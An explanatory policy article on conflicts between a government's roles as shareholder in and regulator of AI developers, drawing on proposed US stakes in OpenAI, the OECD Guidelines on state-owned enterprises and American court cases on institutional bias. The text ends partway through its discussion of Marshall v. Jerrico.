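# Separating the State's Roles as Owner and Regulator of AI Firms

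## The state as shareholder and as regulator of AI firms

Many governments own shares in companies they also regulate. As an investor, such a government bears part of the cost of the rules it writes and enforces. The standard advice is to give the two roles to separate offices with separate instructions. Its best-known source is a set of guidelines on state-owned enterprises (roughly, firms that a state controls through ownership) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The advice became relevant to AI in 2025 and 2026, when the US government bought stakes in chipmakers and began to discuss owning part of the frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable AI models.

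### A delayed release

In June 2026, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming launch of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. On 26 June, OpenAI released Sol only to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). There were around 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI gave everyone else access on 9 July.

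The government owned no part of OpenAI at the time, but a 5% stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. A delay that lowered that valuation by even 1% would have cost the government about $426 million on paper. A shareholder would also have noticed that the two best models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic were off the market for most of June, which made it a good month to win customers, and that OpenAI had confidentially filed to list on the stock exchange. A shareholder would still care about safety, since a disaster would hurt the share price. But if criminals used the model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the damage would fall on the hospital and its patients, and OpenAI would bear little of the loss unless somebody sued.

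A safety regulator would first consider the risk that an attacker could use Sol against a hospital. Sol's largest gains were in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Roytburg and Nolan reported that in OpenAI's own tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, and OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. A regulator would want to know whether a patient attacker could complete the exploit, and whether two more weeks of testing would answer that question. It should also weigh lost sales, because customers who defend networks want the tool too, but it should not consider that some of the lost money would have gone to the government.

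The supposition was plausible. Six days after the delay, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government such a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would then have a "vested interest" in whether to limit a release. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is understood to have raised the idea of a stake with President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick and Bessent were also among the officials with whom Altman had what he described in an interview as a "collaborative back and forth" before the wide release (Fortune, 2026).

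### Two functions and their powers

The *ownership function* is what the state does as a shareholder. It votes at shareholders' meetings, appoints and removes directors, sets financial targets, presses for dividends or reinvestment, and decides when to buy or sell shares. The *regulatory function* is what the state does as a public authority. It makes rules, grants and refuses licences, inspects and tests, orders products off the market, and imposes penalties.

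A rough test of whether the state is acting as shareholder or regulator is whether a private investor with the same shares could do the same thing. A pension fund that owns a tenth of a company can vote against its chairman, but it cannot forbid the company or its competitors to export. Ownership powers come from company law and contracts and apply only to the firm in question, while regulatory powers come from public law and apply to the whole industry, including firms in which the state has no money.

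The US government's role as a regulator of AI firms has been unclear. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order bars any mandatory licence, so when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. This informality matters for separating the state's roles because, without published criteria, outsiders have little basis for checking whether a financial interest influenced a licensing decision.

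The Commerce Department already acts as both shareholder and regulator. It invested in the chipmaker Intel, and it imposed the June export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.6. Its shares and its rules have so far concerned different firms, but if it held a stake in a frontier developer, it would own part of a company it also regulates.

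### What each kind of state interest brings

A state can profit from a company, control it or learn things from it, and the legal form of its interest decides which.

A state that fully owns a firm gets all the profit, every vote and, in practice, whatever information it asks managers for. With a majority stake, it still normally chooses the board, but it shares the profit with other investors, and company law usually gives them some protection against decisions made at their expense.

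When the state holds less than half the votes, its influence depends on who else holds shares. The US government owns about a tenth of Intel, which makes it the largest shareholder, as a speaker notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The same stake would not let it decide anything in a company whose founder keeps 60% of the votes. A minority shareholder in a listed company normally gets the same reports as everybody else, unless it also has a board seat or a contract that entitles it to more information.

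A *golden share* is nearly the reverse of an ordinary holding: almost no money, but special rights such as a veto over major decisions or a seat on the board. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's takeover by Nippon Steel, so a regulatory power bought an ownership power. (Chinese authorities use similar shares in technology firms.)

*Warrants* are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. They carry no votes until the holder uses them to buy shares. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares rise to $30, the holder gains $10 a share. If the shares fall to $10, the holder lets the warrant lapse. A government that holds only warrants therefore gains when the share price rises and avoids most of the loss when it falls, which ought to make it, if anything, more tolerant of risk than an ordinary shareholder.

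A *revenue share* pays the state a percentage of sales whether or not the firm makes a profit, and carries no voting rights. The state needs to see little beyond the firm's sales figures. Nvidia and AMD, which design most of the chips used for AI, agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. This arrangement combines the roles of owner and regulator more closely than any other in the industry so far. A government with ordinary shares in Nvidia would gain from all the firm's business, but under the revenue share it earns only on the sales it permits, so it forgoes income when it refuses a licence on security grounds.

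Finally, the state can hold any of these through an intermediary, such as a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or a public investment bank like France's Bpifrance. The intermediary's managers then cast the votes and read the accounts, and the money goes to the intermediary first. American politicians usually cite the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. It has accumulated oil revenue since 1976 and now holds $91 billion. It pays residents a yearly dividend, set at $1,200 for 2026, and helps finance the state budget (Fortune, 2026). An intermediary partly separates the minister who regulates from the shares, to a degree that depends on who appoints the managers and what goals they must pursue.

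### Who holds what

Most of the confirmed holdings are American and are in the supply chain. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a briefing published on 28 August 2026 by the US Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists federal equity in chip and quantum computing firms, but reports only proposals and talks about stakes in AI developers. Chinese government funds have invested directly in AI firms for more than a decade, and the United Kingdom launched a fund for AI start-ups in 2026. The evidence for the Gulf is more limited. The website UAE Preferred describes the United Arab Emirates as backing OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, but does not name the investing body or give the size of any holding.

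State interests in AI developers and their suppliers, at the latest date reported before December 2026:

| Holder | Firm | Size | Rights | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Intel (US chipmaker) | $8.9 billion; 9.9% | Shares; largest shareholder | Acquired August 2025 | Congressional Research Service; Axios; Council on Foreign Relations |
| US Commerce Department | xLight (US chip technology start-up) | $150 million | Shares | August 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
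| US Commerce Department | Seven semiconductor firms, including GlobalFoundries | $874 million | Equity, under letters of intent | July 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| US government | Nvidia and AMD (US chip designers) | 15% of revenue from chip sales to China | Money only, tied to export licences | Agreed 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese government venture funds | Chinese AI firms | No total stated | Often some decision-making rights | August 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
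| UK sovereign AI fund | British AI start-ups | £500 million for the whole fund | Not stated | Launched 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| United Arab Emirates | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (US frontier developers) | Not stated | Not stated | 2026 | UAE Preferred |

The US government has committed less money to equity stakes than the number of deals suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' speaker counts about 30 deals, but CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* found that Intel accounted for most of the $10 billion committed when it was written. The July semiconductor deals and a further $2 billion for nine quantum computing firms have been announced through letters of intent but not completed.

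The Chinese state's ownership of AI firms is hard to measure. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture funding, 71% received the government's money first. The state therefore often invests early among these firms, but the figure does not show how much of any firm it owns or whether the firm is near the frontier.

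A government stake in a supplier raises a milder problem than a stake in a developer, because a supplier such as Intel does not seek approval to release chatbots. Still, Intel's sales depend on how fast other companies build data centres, so a government that owns shares in chipmakers has a reason to want the whole AI industry to grow. A rule that slowed every developer equally would reduce the value of those shares.

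The conflict between the two roles also depends on where the firm is based. The United States both regulates Intel and owns part of it. An Emirati fund with shares in OpenAI would have an owner's interest, but the United States would make the main regulatory decisions about OpenAI's models, and its regulator would see the fund as another foreign investor. The Emirates would face the full conflict only over what OpenAI does on Emirati soil, for example in a data centre.

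### Proposals for public stakes in frontier developers

The idea of a federal stake in OpenAI came from the company itself, and Altman first pitched it to the administration in early 2025. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. The fund would buy "diversified, long-term assets" in both AI companies and firms that adopt AI, according to a passage quoted in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Such a fund would not depend heavily on one developer's fortunes.

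Under the narrower plan that surfaced in July, every leading US developer would put 5% of its equity into a fund modelled on Alaska's. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, and if they stayed out, the public would own part of OpenAI but of none of its competitors. OpenAI again said it wanted to share the gains. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the plan looked more like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. OpenAI could have had both motives. Axios expected such a deal to need an act of Congress, because the Intel purchase relied on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chipmaking.

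Trump liked the idea of public stakes in AI firms. In June he told reporters that they would be "almost" a partnership with the American public and would make people rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), which reported that stakes of 1% to 5% were under discussion. He had already ordered work on a US sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but little had come of it by the summer of 2026. His former AI adviser David Sacks disliked the much larger stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted, but admitted that the proposal resonated even with conservatives, Fortune (2026) reported.

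Anthropic's position is more tentative than its opponents and would-be allies suggest. A summary of Sanders's bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, credits the company with proposing national wealth funds that hold stakes in AI. The summary links to Anthropic's collection of economic policy ideas, which warns that they are not necessarily the company's own positions. In its own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic mentions sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as measures policymakers might need if AI caused unprecedented unemployment, but says it is less certain of the right answers there.

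Critics of these schemes have mostly focused on the state's double role as shareholder and regulator. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that a government might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* predicts that public shareholding would push the government to remove regulations and suppress competition, though it does not reject the idea outright. The objection is strongest against a stake held purely for financial return, which is roughly what Altman and Trump have described.

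Sanders wants the voting rights as well. His bill, S. 4825, introduced on 18 June 2026, would take half the stock of every AI company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, through a one-time tax payable in shares. It also covers data centres and computing infrastructure, so it would reach well beyond the frontier developers. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office presents his argument that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and that the public "must have the ability to slow it down".

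The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would manage the shares and vote them to block harmful decisions. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Republicans have since lost both houses in the November midterm elections, but Trump can still veto the bill, and the Congressional Research Service says the companies or their shareholders may challenge it as unconstitutional.

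The bill gives both aims to one commission, whose members would have to promote public safety and fair competition as well as financial solvency. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so it would have no purchase price to lose, but the fund's payments would fall with the companies' value. The fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year, about $350 billion on the office's estimate of $7 trillion, or slightly more than $1,000 a person. If the commission voted to slow the companies down and their value fell by a fifth, the yearly payment would drop to a little over $800 a person.

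## What the OECD Guidelines say about separating ownership from regulation

The commission in Sanders's bill would manage the public's shares and also decide which corporate plans were too dangerous to go ahead. Since 2005, the OECD has advised governments to keep such roles separate. Its Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises are the standard reference on the subject, but the OECD wrote them for companies that a government controls, mainly in industries like energy, transport and telecommunications. They may not cover a small stake in an AI developer.

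### Three editions

Work on the Guidelines began in June 2002, when an OECD steering group asked officials from the member countries for non-binding advice on how a state should behave as an owner. In his foreword to the 2005 edition, Secretary-General Donald Johnston wrote that governments found it hard to do an owner's work, such as choosing directors, without meddling in management, and to use their regulatory powers without distorting competition. To prevent such distortion, the OECD recommended in the first provision "a clear separation between the state's ownership function and other state functions" that could affect conditions for state-owned firms, particularly market regulation.

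The second edition, published in July 2015 (OECD, 2015), added advice on when a state should own companies and expanded its guidance on competition between state-owned and private firms. The separation provision is now Guideline III.A, in a chapter on state-owned enterprises in the marketplace.

Ministers from the member countries approved the current edition on 3 May 2024. State-owned firms had become much more prominent by then. The OECD's latest survey of national practice, *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024), counted 126 of them among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 in 2000. The ministers strengthened the provisions on fair competition, integrity and transparency, and added a chapter on sustainability. Guideline III.A now covers "market regulation and policy-making", where the 2005 version mentioned only regulation. A ministry that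 doesn't license or inspect firms can therefore still be the wrong body to hold the state's shares if it sets policy for the industry.

### Legal status

The Guidelines are an appendix to the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which the OECD's governing Council last revised in 2024. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but it expresses a political commitment, and the OECD expects the countries that adhere to it to do their best to comply. These are the 38 members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and any non-members that have signed up after a review by the OECD's working party on state ownership. China and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments both invest in AI, are not members, although China took part in the working party's discussions of the 2015 edition.

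Each government may choose how to reach the recommended outcomes, and domestic law takes precedence over the Guidelines. If the US Commerce Department bought shares in OpenAI and kept regulating Anthropic, Anthropic could not win a lawsuit by citing Guideline III.A alone. It could, however, point out that the United States belongs to the OECD, which has recommended separation for more than twenty years.

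### Why the OECD wants the roles apart

The OECD Guidelines recommend separating ownership from regulation mainly to keep competition fair. According to the annotations, the official commentary on each guideline, a state that makes policy, regulates a market and owns a company in it becomes "a major market player and an arbitrator" at once. Suppose the US government owned part of OpenAI and had to decide whether Anthropic could release its next model. Delay would help OpenAI win customers, and the government would share in the gain. Even if the officials in charge ignored this, Anthropic would have reason to doubt their impartiality, and the OECD tells governments to take account of perceived conflicts of interest as well as real ones.

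A regulator can also find it awkward to act against a company its own government owns. The OECD has warned since 2015 of friction inside the state when one office brings a case against a firm the government controls. For example, if a safety agency fined a wholly state-owned developer, the state would be paying itself, and the fine would deter the company only if its managers suffered for it in some other way.

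The OECD also calls for separating ownership from state offices that buy from the company or supply it. A defence ministry that uses a developer's models wants them cheap, while a shareholder wants them to earn a good margin, so the ministry should not vote the state's shares. The OECD's anti-corruption guidelines repeat the call for separation, because an official who holds both sets of powers has more favours to trade.

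### Industrial policy

Industrial policy means government efforts to build up particular industries, for example with subsidies for chip factories. The OECD accepts that a state may own companies for this purpose. It listed industrial policy among the usual reasons for state ownership in the 2005 and 2015 editions, and in the current annotations it still accepts that a state may want to keep certain industries under national ownership. However, it objects to one office both making the policy and acting as the shareholder. In the 2024 survey, the OECD names industrial policy, along with market regulation, as an activity that may conflict with ownership.

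According to the annotations, mixing the two easily leads to confused goals and to conflicts between branches of the state. For example, a ministry that wants more chips made at home and owns a large part of a chipmaker might press the company to build a factory that will lose money for ten years. If profits then fell, nobody outside the ministry could tell whether the managers had done badly or the factory was expensive. The ministry would have a strong incentive to hide the difference, and it could use subsidies or tariffs to rescue its own investment.

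When the policy ministry and the shareholding office are separate, they may still coordinate, but the ministry has to tell the shareholding office what it wants, which makes the cost easier to see. The OECD recommends that a government publish any policy goals it gives a state-owned firm and link them to the firm's main business. Any private shareholders should know how the goals could affect the firm's results.

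The US Commerce Department is both a shareholder and a regulator. It also makes industrial policy, as it did when it bought its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act.

### What the shareholder should do

The OECD uses the term *ownership entity* for the part of the state that exercises the ownership function. It recommends a single ownership entity, either independent or under one minister. If a country cannot do this, the OECD recommends that another body coordinate the offices that hold shares.

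Under the OECD Guidelines, the ownership entity should attend shareholders' meetings and vote, or explain why it did not. It should help to choose directors on merit, set financial targets, state how much risk it will accept, and check the results. It answers to the legislature or another body that represents the public. It should also stay out of daily business, record its contacts with the company, and publish the types of decisions on which it can give instructions. An ownership entity that wanted a wholly state-owned developer to be more cautious would put this in its published expectations rather than telephone the chief executive in the week before a launch. In a company with other investors, it could normally communicate its expectations only as any large shareholder might.

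The OECD Guidelines also cover who may sit on a state-owned firm's board. Politicians who can materially influence the firm's operating conditions should not serve, and those who have left office should wait for a fixed period before they join. Civil servants may be directors if they are qualified, but they should not take part in regulatory decisions about the same firm.

The OECD also holds that the state as shareholder should learn no more about a company than its shares entitle it to. This rule would be unusually important for AI, because a government that tests models before release may discover a serious flaw weeks before investors do. If the Commerce Department held shares in OpenAI, the people managing those shares should not see confidential test results from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Otherwise they could sell before a flaw became public, or press for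 a quiet fix to protect the share price.

### What the regulator should do

The OECD Guidelines say much less about regulators. They recommend that the part of government that regulates a state-owned firm be separate from the part that holds its shares. The regulator should apply the same laws to state-owned firms as to their competitors, with no exemptions in law or in practice. Competitors should be able to challenge the firm, or the state as its owner, before an unbiased court or arbitrator without fear of retaliation.

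The Guidelines contain no rules on who should appoint a regulator, how long the appointment should last or where the regulator's budget should come from. *Governing the good state shareholder* (2018), an article on the 2015 edition, describes the OECD's method as governing the shareholder's internal make-up, decisions and objectives. This method can give a country a professional ownership entity but leave its regulator exposed to political pressure. If a president could dismiss the head of the safety agency at will, a president who wanted a developer's share price to rise could pressure the agency instead of the ownership entity.

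### Which companies the Guidelines cover

The OECD defines a state-owned enterprise as any undertaking that national law recognises as an enterprise and in which the state exercises ownership or control. It must also carry on an economic activity, which means selling goods or services that a private firm could in principle sell for profit. Every frontier AI developer does this, so whether one counts as a state-owned enterprise depends on whether the state owns or controls it.

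A company counts as state-owned if the state directly holds a majority stake. If the holding is smaller or indirect, the state must control the company, either by ultimately holding most of the votes or by having an equivalent degree of power, which the OECD calls "decisive influence". This influence may come from the power to appoint the chief executive or most of the board, a veto over important decisions, or agreements with other shareholders that give the state control. Several small public holdings can also add up to control. For example, a state with 20% of the votes has a majority if its pension fund and development bank hold another 35% and act together with it. The OECD expects governments to settle doubtful cases one by one.

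The current definition sets no minimum shareholding, whether 10% or any other figure. Whether a company is a state-owned enterprise depends on whether the state controls it, and the same test applies to a 9% holding as to a 40% one. Not all countries use this definition in their own laws and statistics, so Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas (2026), who describe a new OECD dataset of state-owned firms, had to apply a single definition.

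The OECD does not normally count good-faith regulation as state control. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and then cleared the first customers, it strongly influenced an important commercial decision, but this did not make OpenAI a state-owned enterprise. The OECD also normally excludes companies that a government holds for a limited, well-defined period after a bankruptcy or similar procedure. The Guidelines might therefore not apply to a government that took over a failed AI developer in this way, at a time when it badly wanted the company to recover so it could get its money back.

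### A passive stake of 9.9%

A government might own 9.9% of a developer, about the size of the US stake in Intel, with no board seat, veto or agreement with other shareholders. If no other public body owns shares, the government has no decisive influence, so the Guidelines do not cover the developer.

The OECD's concern that politicians will run the company badly also has little force here, because they would have no means of running it. But at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $84 billion, and a lenient safety rule could raise its value even if the government never voted its shares. The argument against the state being both player and arbitrator therefore applies almost as much as it would to a controlling owner with the same sum at risk. In the 2005 edition, the OECD said that many of the Guidelines were also useful where the state keeps a relatively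 small stake.

Passivity does not fit well with the OECD's other advice, though. The annotations recommend that a state with a minority holding be an "informed and active shareholder". This is sensible for an ordinary company, since an inattentive owner lets managers do as they please. But when a government also regulates the developer it partly owns, being an active shareholder gives it more contact with the company and more chances to mix the roles. A government could reasonably choose to stay passive in this case and accept somewhat weaker oversight of the managers.

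### A golden share with a board seat

Suppose the government holds only 1% of the shares, but they carry special rights, including one seat on a board of nine. Whether the developer counts as a state-owned enterprise under the OECD Guidelines depends on the other rights. One director in nine can be outvoted, so the seat alone does not give the government control. A veto over moving the headquarters abroad probably does not either. If the government could veto the annual budget, the choice of chief executive or the release of any new model, there would be a good case that it had decisive influence, and the developer could be a state-owned enterprise even with 99% of its shares in private hands.

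Outsiders may struggle to tell which case applies. In the OECD survey, 17 of 44 jurisdictions required all state-owned firms to disclose their control structures, which include golden shares and vetoes, and 10 required this of some firms. In another 9, including the United States and the United Kingdom, the information is in legislation or a company register. The remaining 8 had no requirement.

Even a golden share that doesn't give the state control raises the problem of a director's divided loyalties. A director owes duties to the company and learns its secrets. If the director also worked for the safety regulator, the company would have a sympathetic official at the agency, and its competitors would worry that the confidential test results they had given the agency might reach the company. The OECD's rule against directors taking part in regulatory decisions about their own firm fits this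 case well, even if the share doesn't meet the definition's test for control. The financial motive is weaker than with the passive stake, because 1% of OpenAI would be worth about $8.5 billion.

### A wealth fund's holding

The OECD Guidelines exclude companies that the state does not control and in which it holds votes only indirectly, through asset managers or institutional investors such as pension funds. If a wealth fund owned 5% of each leading AI developer and let professional managers vote the shares, the Guidelines would probably not cover the developers. They might still cover the fund itself, since they also apply to state-owned financial institutions.

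Such a fund partly achieves the aim of Guideline III.A, because the people who vote the shares no longer work beside the people who write the rules. But the state still has a financial interest. If the fund paid every citizen a yearly dividend, as Alaska's does for its residents, a president facing an election would not want a safety rule to reduce the payment.

Sanders's fund, by contrast, would hold half the stock, just short of a majority if all shares carry equal votes. The other half would belong to many investors who rarely vote together, so the commission would win almost every vote. That looks like control, and the exception for asset managers applies only where there is no control. The developers would then be state-owned enterprises, and the OECD would want a body other than the commission to formulate safety policy for the industry.

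The definition also leaves out the revenue share that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay for their export licences. The government gets no shares or votes from it, so neither company becomes a state-owned enterprise, even though the official who grants a licence also brings in money for the government. The OECD based its definition on control because it wanted to improve how states run companies. But a regulator's temptation comes from the money, and a state can receive a lot of money from a company it doesn't control.

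### Ownership models and national practice

Countries organise their shareholdings in several ways. In a centralised model, one body acts as shareholder for all or most state-owned firms. This takes the shares away from the ministries that regulate particular industries and brings financial experts together. It also concentrates corporate power, which the OECD warns is risky where corruption is common or the rule of law is weak. In a coordinating model, the ministries keep their shares while a specialist unit advises them and monitors the firms, so ownership is separate from regulation only if the ministry holding a firm's shares does not also regulate its industry. In a dispersed model, each ministry holds the shares of companies in its own field, so the transport ministry may own the railway and also write the rules for its competitors. Such a ministry knows the industry well but has the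 conflict of interest that Guideline III.A is supposed to prevent.

The OECD's survey sorts countries by ownership model and does not count how many have actually separated ownership from regulation. The closest figures are these, for 55 jurisdictions:

| Ownership model | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One central body that only performs the ownership role | 6 | Italy, Korea, Sweden |
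| One central portfolio, with other firms under various ministries | 11 | France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Coordinating body, with shares under various ministries | 12 | India, New Zealand, United Kingdom |
| Two ministries jointly own each firm | 7 | Australia, Brazil, Switzerland |
| Two or more bodies, each with its own portfolio | 4 | Belgium, China, Malaysia |
| Dispersed among many ministries or other institutions | 15 | Canada, Germany, Japan, United States |

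The centralised and coordinated groups in the first three rows make up 53% of the total, up from 41% in 2021. The dispersed group also grew, from 17% to 27%. The OECD attributes this partly to countries moving away from good practice and partly to new jurisdictions in the sample, so the trend is less clear than it appears from either pair of figures.

A country's ownership model is an imperfect guide to whether it separates ownership from regulation. The OECD writes that dispersed ownership makes it "challenging" to keep ownership apart from regulation and policy, but a country can still do so if the ministry holding a company's shares has no power over that company's market. A central ownership body can also sit inside a ministry that has other responsibilities. Sweden is one of the six countries in the strictest group, yet its 2020 ownership policy gave most of the ownership work to the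 Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation, which, given its name, presumably had some interest in industrial policy.

The survey also reports that state-owned firms get the same or similar regulatory treatment as private companies in 43 of 54 jurisdictions, though many of these make exceptions, for example for natural monopolies. The figures draw on OECD publications from 2012 and 2021 and mostly cover formal rules. Even where the rules are identical for everybody, a regulator can enforce them only against private firms.

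Governments' own answers also need checking. Croatia, Greece, Iceland, Ireland and New Zealand told the OECD that they had an overall state ownership policy, but the OECD's separate database on market regulation indicated that they did not. The survey lists all five as having none, in line with the database.

### How the OECD judges compliance

The OECD has no penalty for countries that ignore the Guidelines. Its main tool is the country review, in which the working party compares a government's laws and institutions with the recommendations and publishes a list of reforms. Many governments volunteer because non-members must undergo a review to sign up. The working party's next report to the Council on implementation is due in 2029.

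The OECD's general assessments have become more guarded. Before the 2015 edition, the OECD took stock of national reforms and concluded that, with few exceptions, they were consistent with the Guidelines. In the 2024 edition, it writes that implementation still varies considerably between jurisdictions. Both can be true, because the first assessment concerned the direction of reform and the second concerns how far countries have progressed.

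Reviews of individual countries often find that the law has improved faster than the practice. In its review of Ukraine, the OECD (2026) praised a new law on state-owned enterprises and a new ownership policy, but found that persistent gaps in implementation hampered enforcement. In the Philippines, a 2011 law requires a "clear separation" of functions, and the competition authority may investigate government-owned companies. According to OECD comments reported by BusinessWorld, the authority had not yet taken any enforcement action against them. The companies may not have broken the rules, but the OECD also found that public procurement tended to favour them. It urged the government to improve cooperation between the competition authority and the body that oversees state-owned firms.

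## When the state's shareholding is a conflict of interest

The OECD's case for separation depends on the risk that a state may regulate a company differently if it profits from it. But governments have a financial interest in almost everything they regulate, if only through taxes, and most of these interests do little harm. American and British courts have had to decide when such an interest is serious enough to disqualify an official. Their cases concerned traffic fines, restaurants and a disused airfield, but the reasoning applies fairly well to a government with shares in an AI developer.

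### Conflict, bias, appearance and capture

A decision-maker has a *conflict of interest* when it has an interest that could distort how it performs a duty, whether or not it does. If the US Commerce Department owned 10% of OpenAI and also decided when OpenAI could release its models, it would have a conflict from the day it got the shares, even if all its later decisions were sound.

*Bias* is an actual distortion of a decision in someone's favour. It would occur if an official approved a release that she would have delayed had the department owned no shares in the company. Bias can also occur without a financial conflict, for example if she admires the company's founder.

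Bias is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the decision the official would have made without the shares. Courts therefore often consider the *appearance of bias*, which means roughly that a sensible outsider who knew the facts would doubt the official's impartiality. Suspicion is not enough; the England and Wales High Court summarised the European case law in *Holding & Barnes Plc, R (on the application of)* (2000) as requiring objectively justified doubts. A competitor who complained that the government wanted OpenAI to win would have a better case if the official who signed the release order also voted the state's shares in OpenAI.

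*Regulatory capture* is a lasting condition in which an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Its causes are usually unrelated to shareholding. An agency's engineers may hope for jobs at the companies they inspect, or the agency may depend on those companies for most of its technical knowledge. Government ownership of shares in a developer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for capture.

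A company that offers the state shares in the hope of gentler treatment creates a conflict of interest for its regulator. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, links OpenAI's offer to political pressure over the risks of its models.

### Private and institutional interests

The main American criminal law on conflicts of interest, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive branch officials other than the president and vice president from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, a prospective employer or any organisation that the official serves as a director or employee.

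A Commerce Department official who owned $50,000 of Intel shares would normally have to sell them, obtain a waiver or stay out of a decision on an Intel export licence. An official who owns no shares may make that decision even though the department paid $8.9 billion for Intel shares, because the department's investment does not count as her financial interest. The law can hardly attribute the government's interests to her as it would those of another employer. If it did, a tax inspector would commit a crime by assessing a company, since the inspector's employer collects the tax.

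*Parliamentary Estates*, Transparency International UK's study of British politicians' property interests, uses a broader definition, under which the organisation someone works for, including a government, can also have a conflict of interest. An institutional conflict is less sordid than a private one, because nobody gets rich from it, but it is harder to remove. If an official owns shares, a colleague can take over the decision, but if the department owns them, that colleague has the same conflict.

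An official may also feel no guilt about an institutional interest. Unlike taking a bribe, which an official knows is wrong, protecting a public investment can seem like part of the job because the money belongs to the public. But the people an unsafe product endangers may not be the ones who gain from the shares. For example, patients in a Canadian hospital would not share in the US Treasury's gains.

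### Traffic fines in Monroeville

*Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) is the leading American case on institutional interests. The mayor of Monroeville, a small Ohio village, also served as a judge. He convicted a man of two traffic offences and fined him $50 for each. The money went to the village, but the mayor was responsible for the village's finances. From 1964 to 1968, his court supplied 37% to 51% of the village's revenue each year.

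In *Ward*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the defendant by seven votes to two. It had already overturned convictions by a mayor who personally received $696.35 in fees and costs, in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The *Ward* majority held that responsibility for a budget could also make a judge partisan. The test was whether the mayor's position offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour the village over the accused. The defendant didn't have to show that the mayor had given in to that temptation.

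Some evidence suggests that money affected law enforcement in Monroeville. Fines under state law went to the county, while fines under village ordinances went to the village, and the police chief testified that he used the ordinances whenever he had a choice. When a new state law threatened to reduce the court's income, the village hired a management consultant. The mayor may still have judged each case fairly.

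The defendant's $100 was only about 0.2% of a year's revenue, but the justices looked at the income from all such cases. The same approach makes sense for AI. Delaying one model might cost a government with shares in the developer very little, but the government's general attitude to delays could affect the value of the whole company.

Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. He pointed out that the mayor had no direct financial stake, and he wasn't willing to assume that mayors would often break their oaths. He would have dealt with the problem case by case. This is probably the best argument against strict rules on institutional interests, since most officials do try to do their jobs. But case-by-case review gives little help to a defendant whose mayor does not, because the defendant would have to prove what was in the mayor's mind.

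The Court still allowed some mayors to act as judges. It distinguished the case from *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), in which the mayor who judged cases in another Ohio town was only one of five members of a commission that ran the town with a city manager, so his connection with the town's finances was too remote to matter. Arrangements like Monroeville's have also survived the ruling in some places. ProPublica's *Fenton Louisiana brought in 1 million through mayors court* describes a village whose mayor acts as judge and whose revenue comes mainly from fines. The village's attorney says the mayor is neutral.

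### Child labour penalties

In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously accepted a much weaker link between penalties and budgets. A Labor Department official had fined a restaurant company $103,000 for breaking child labour rules, and an administrative law judge had cut the fine to $18,500. The company objected that the department's enforcement agency could use such fines to cover its costs, which might encourage officials to impose too many.

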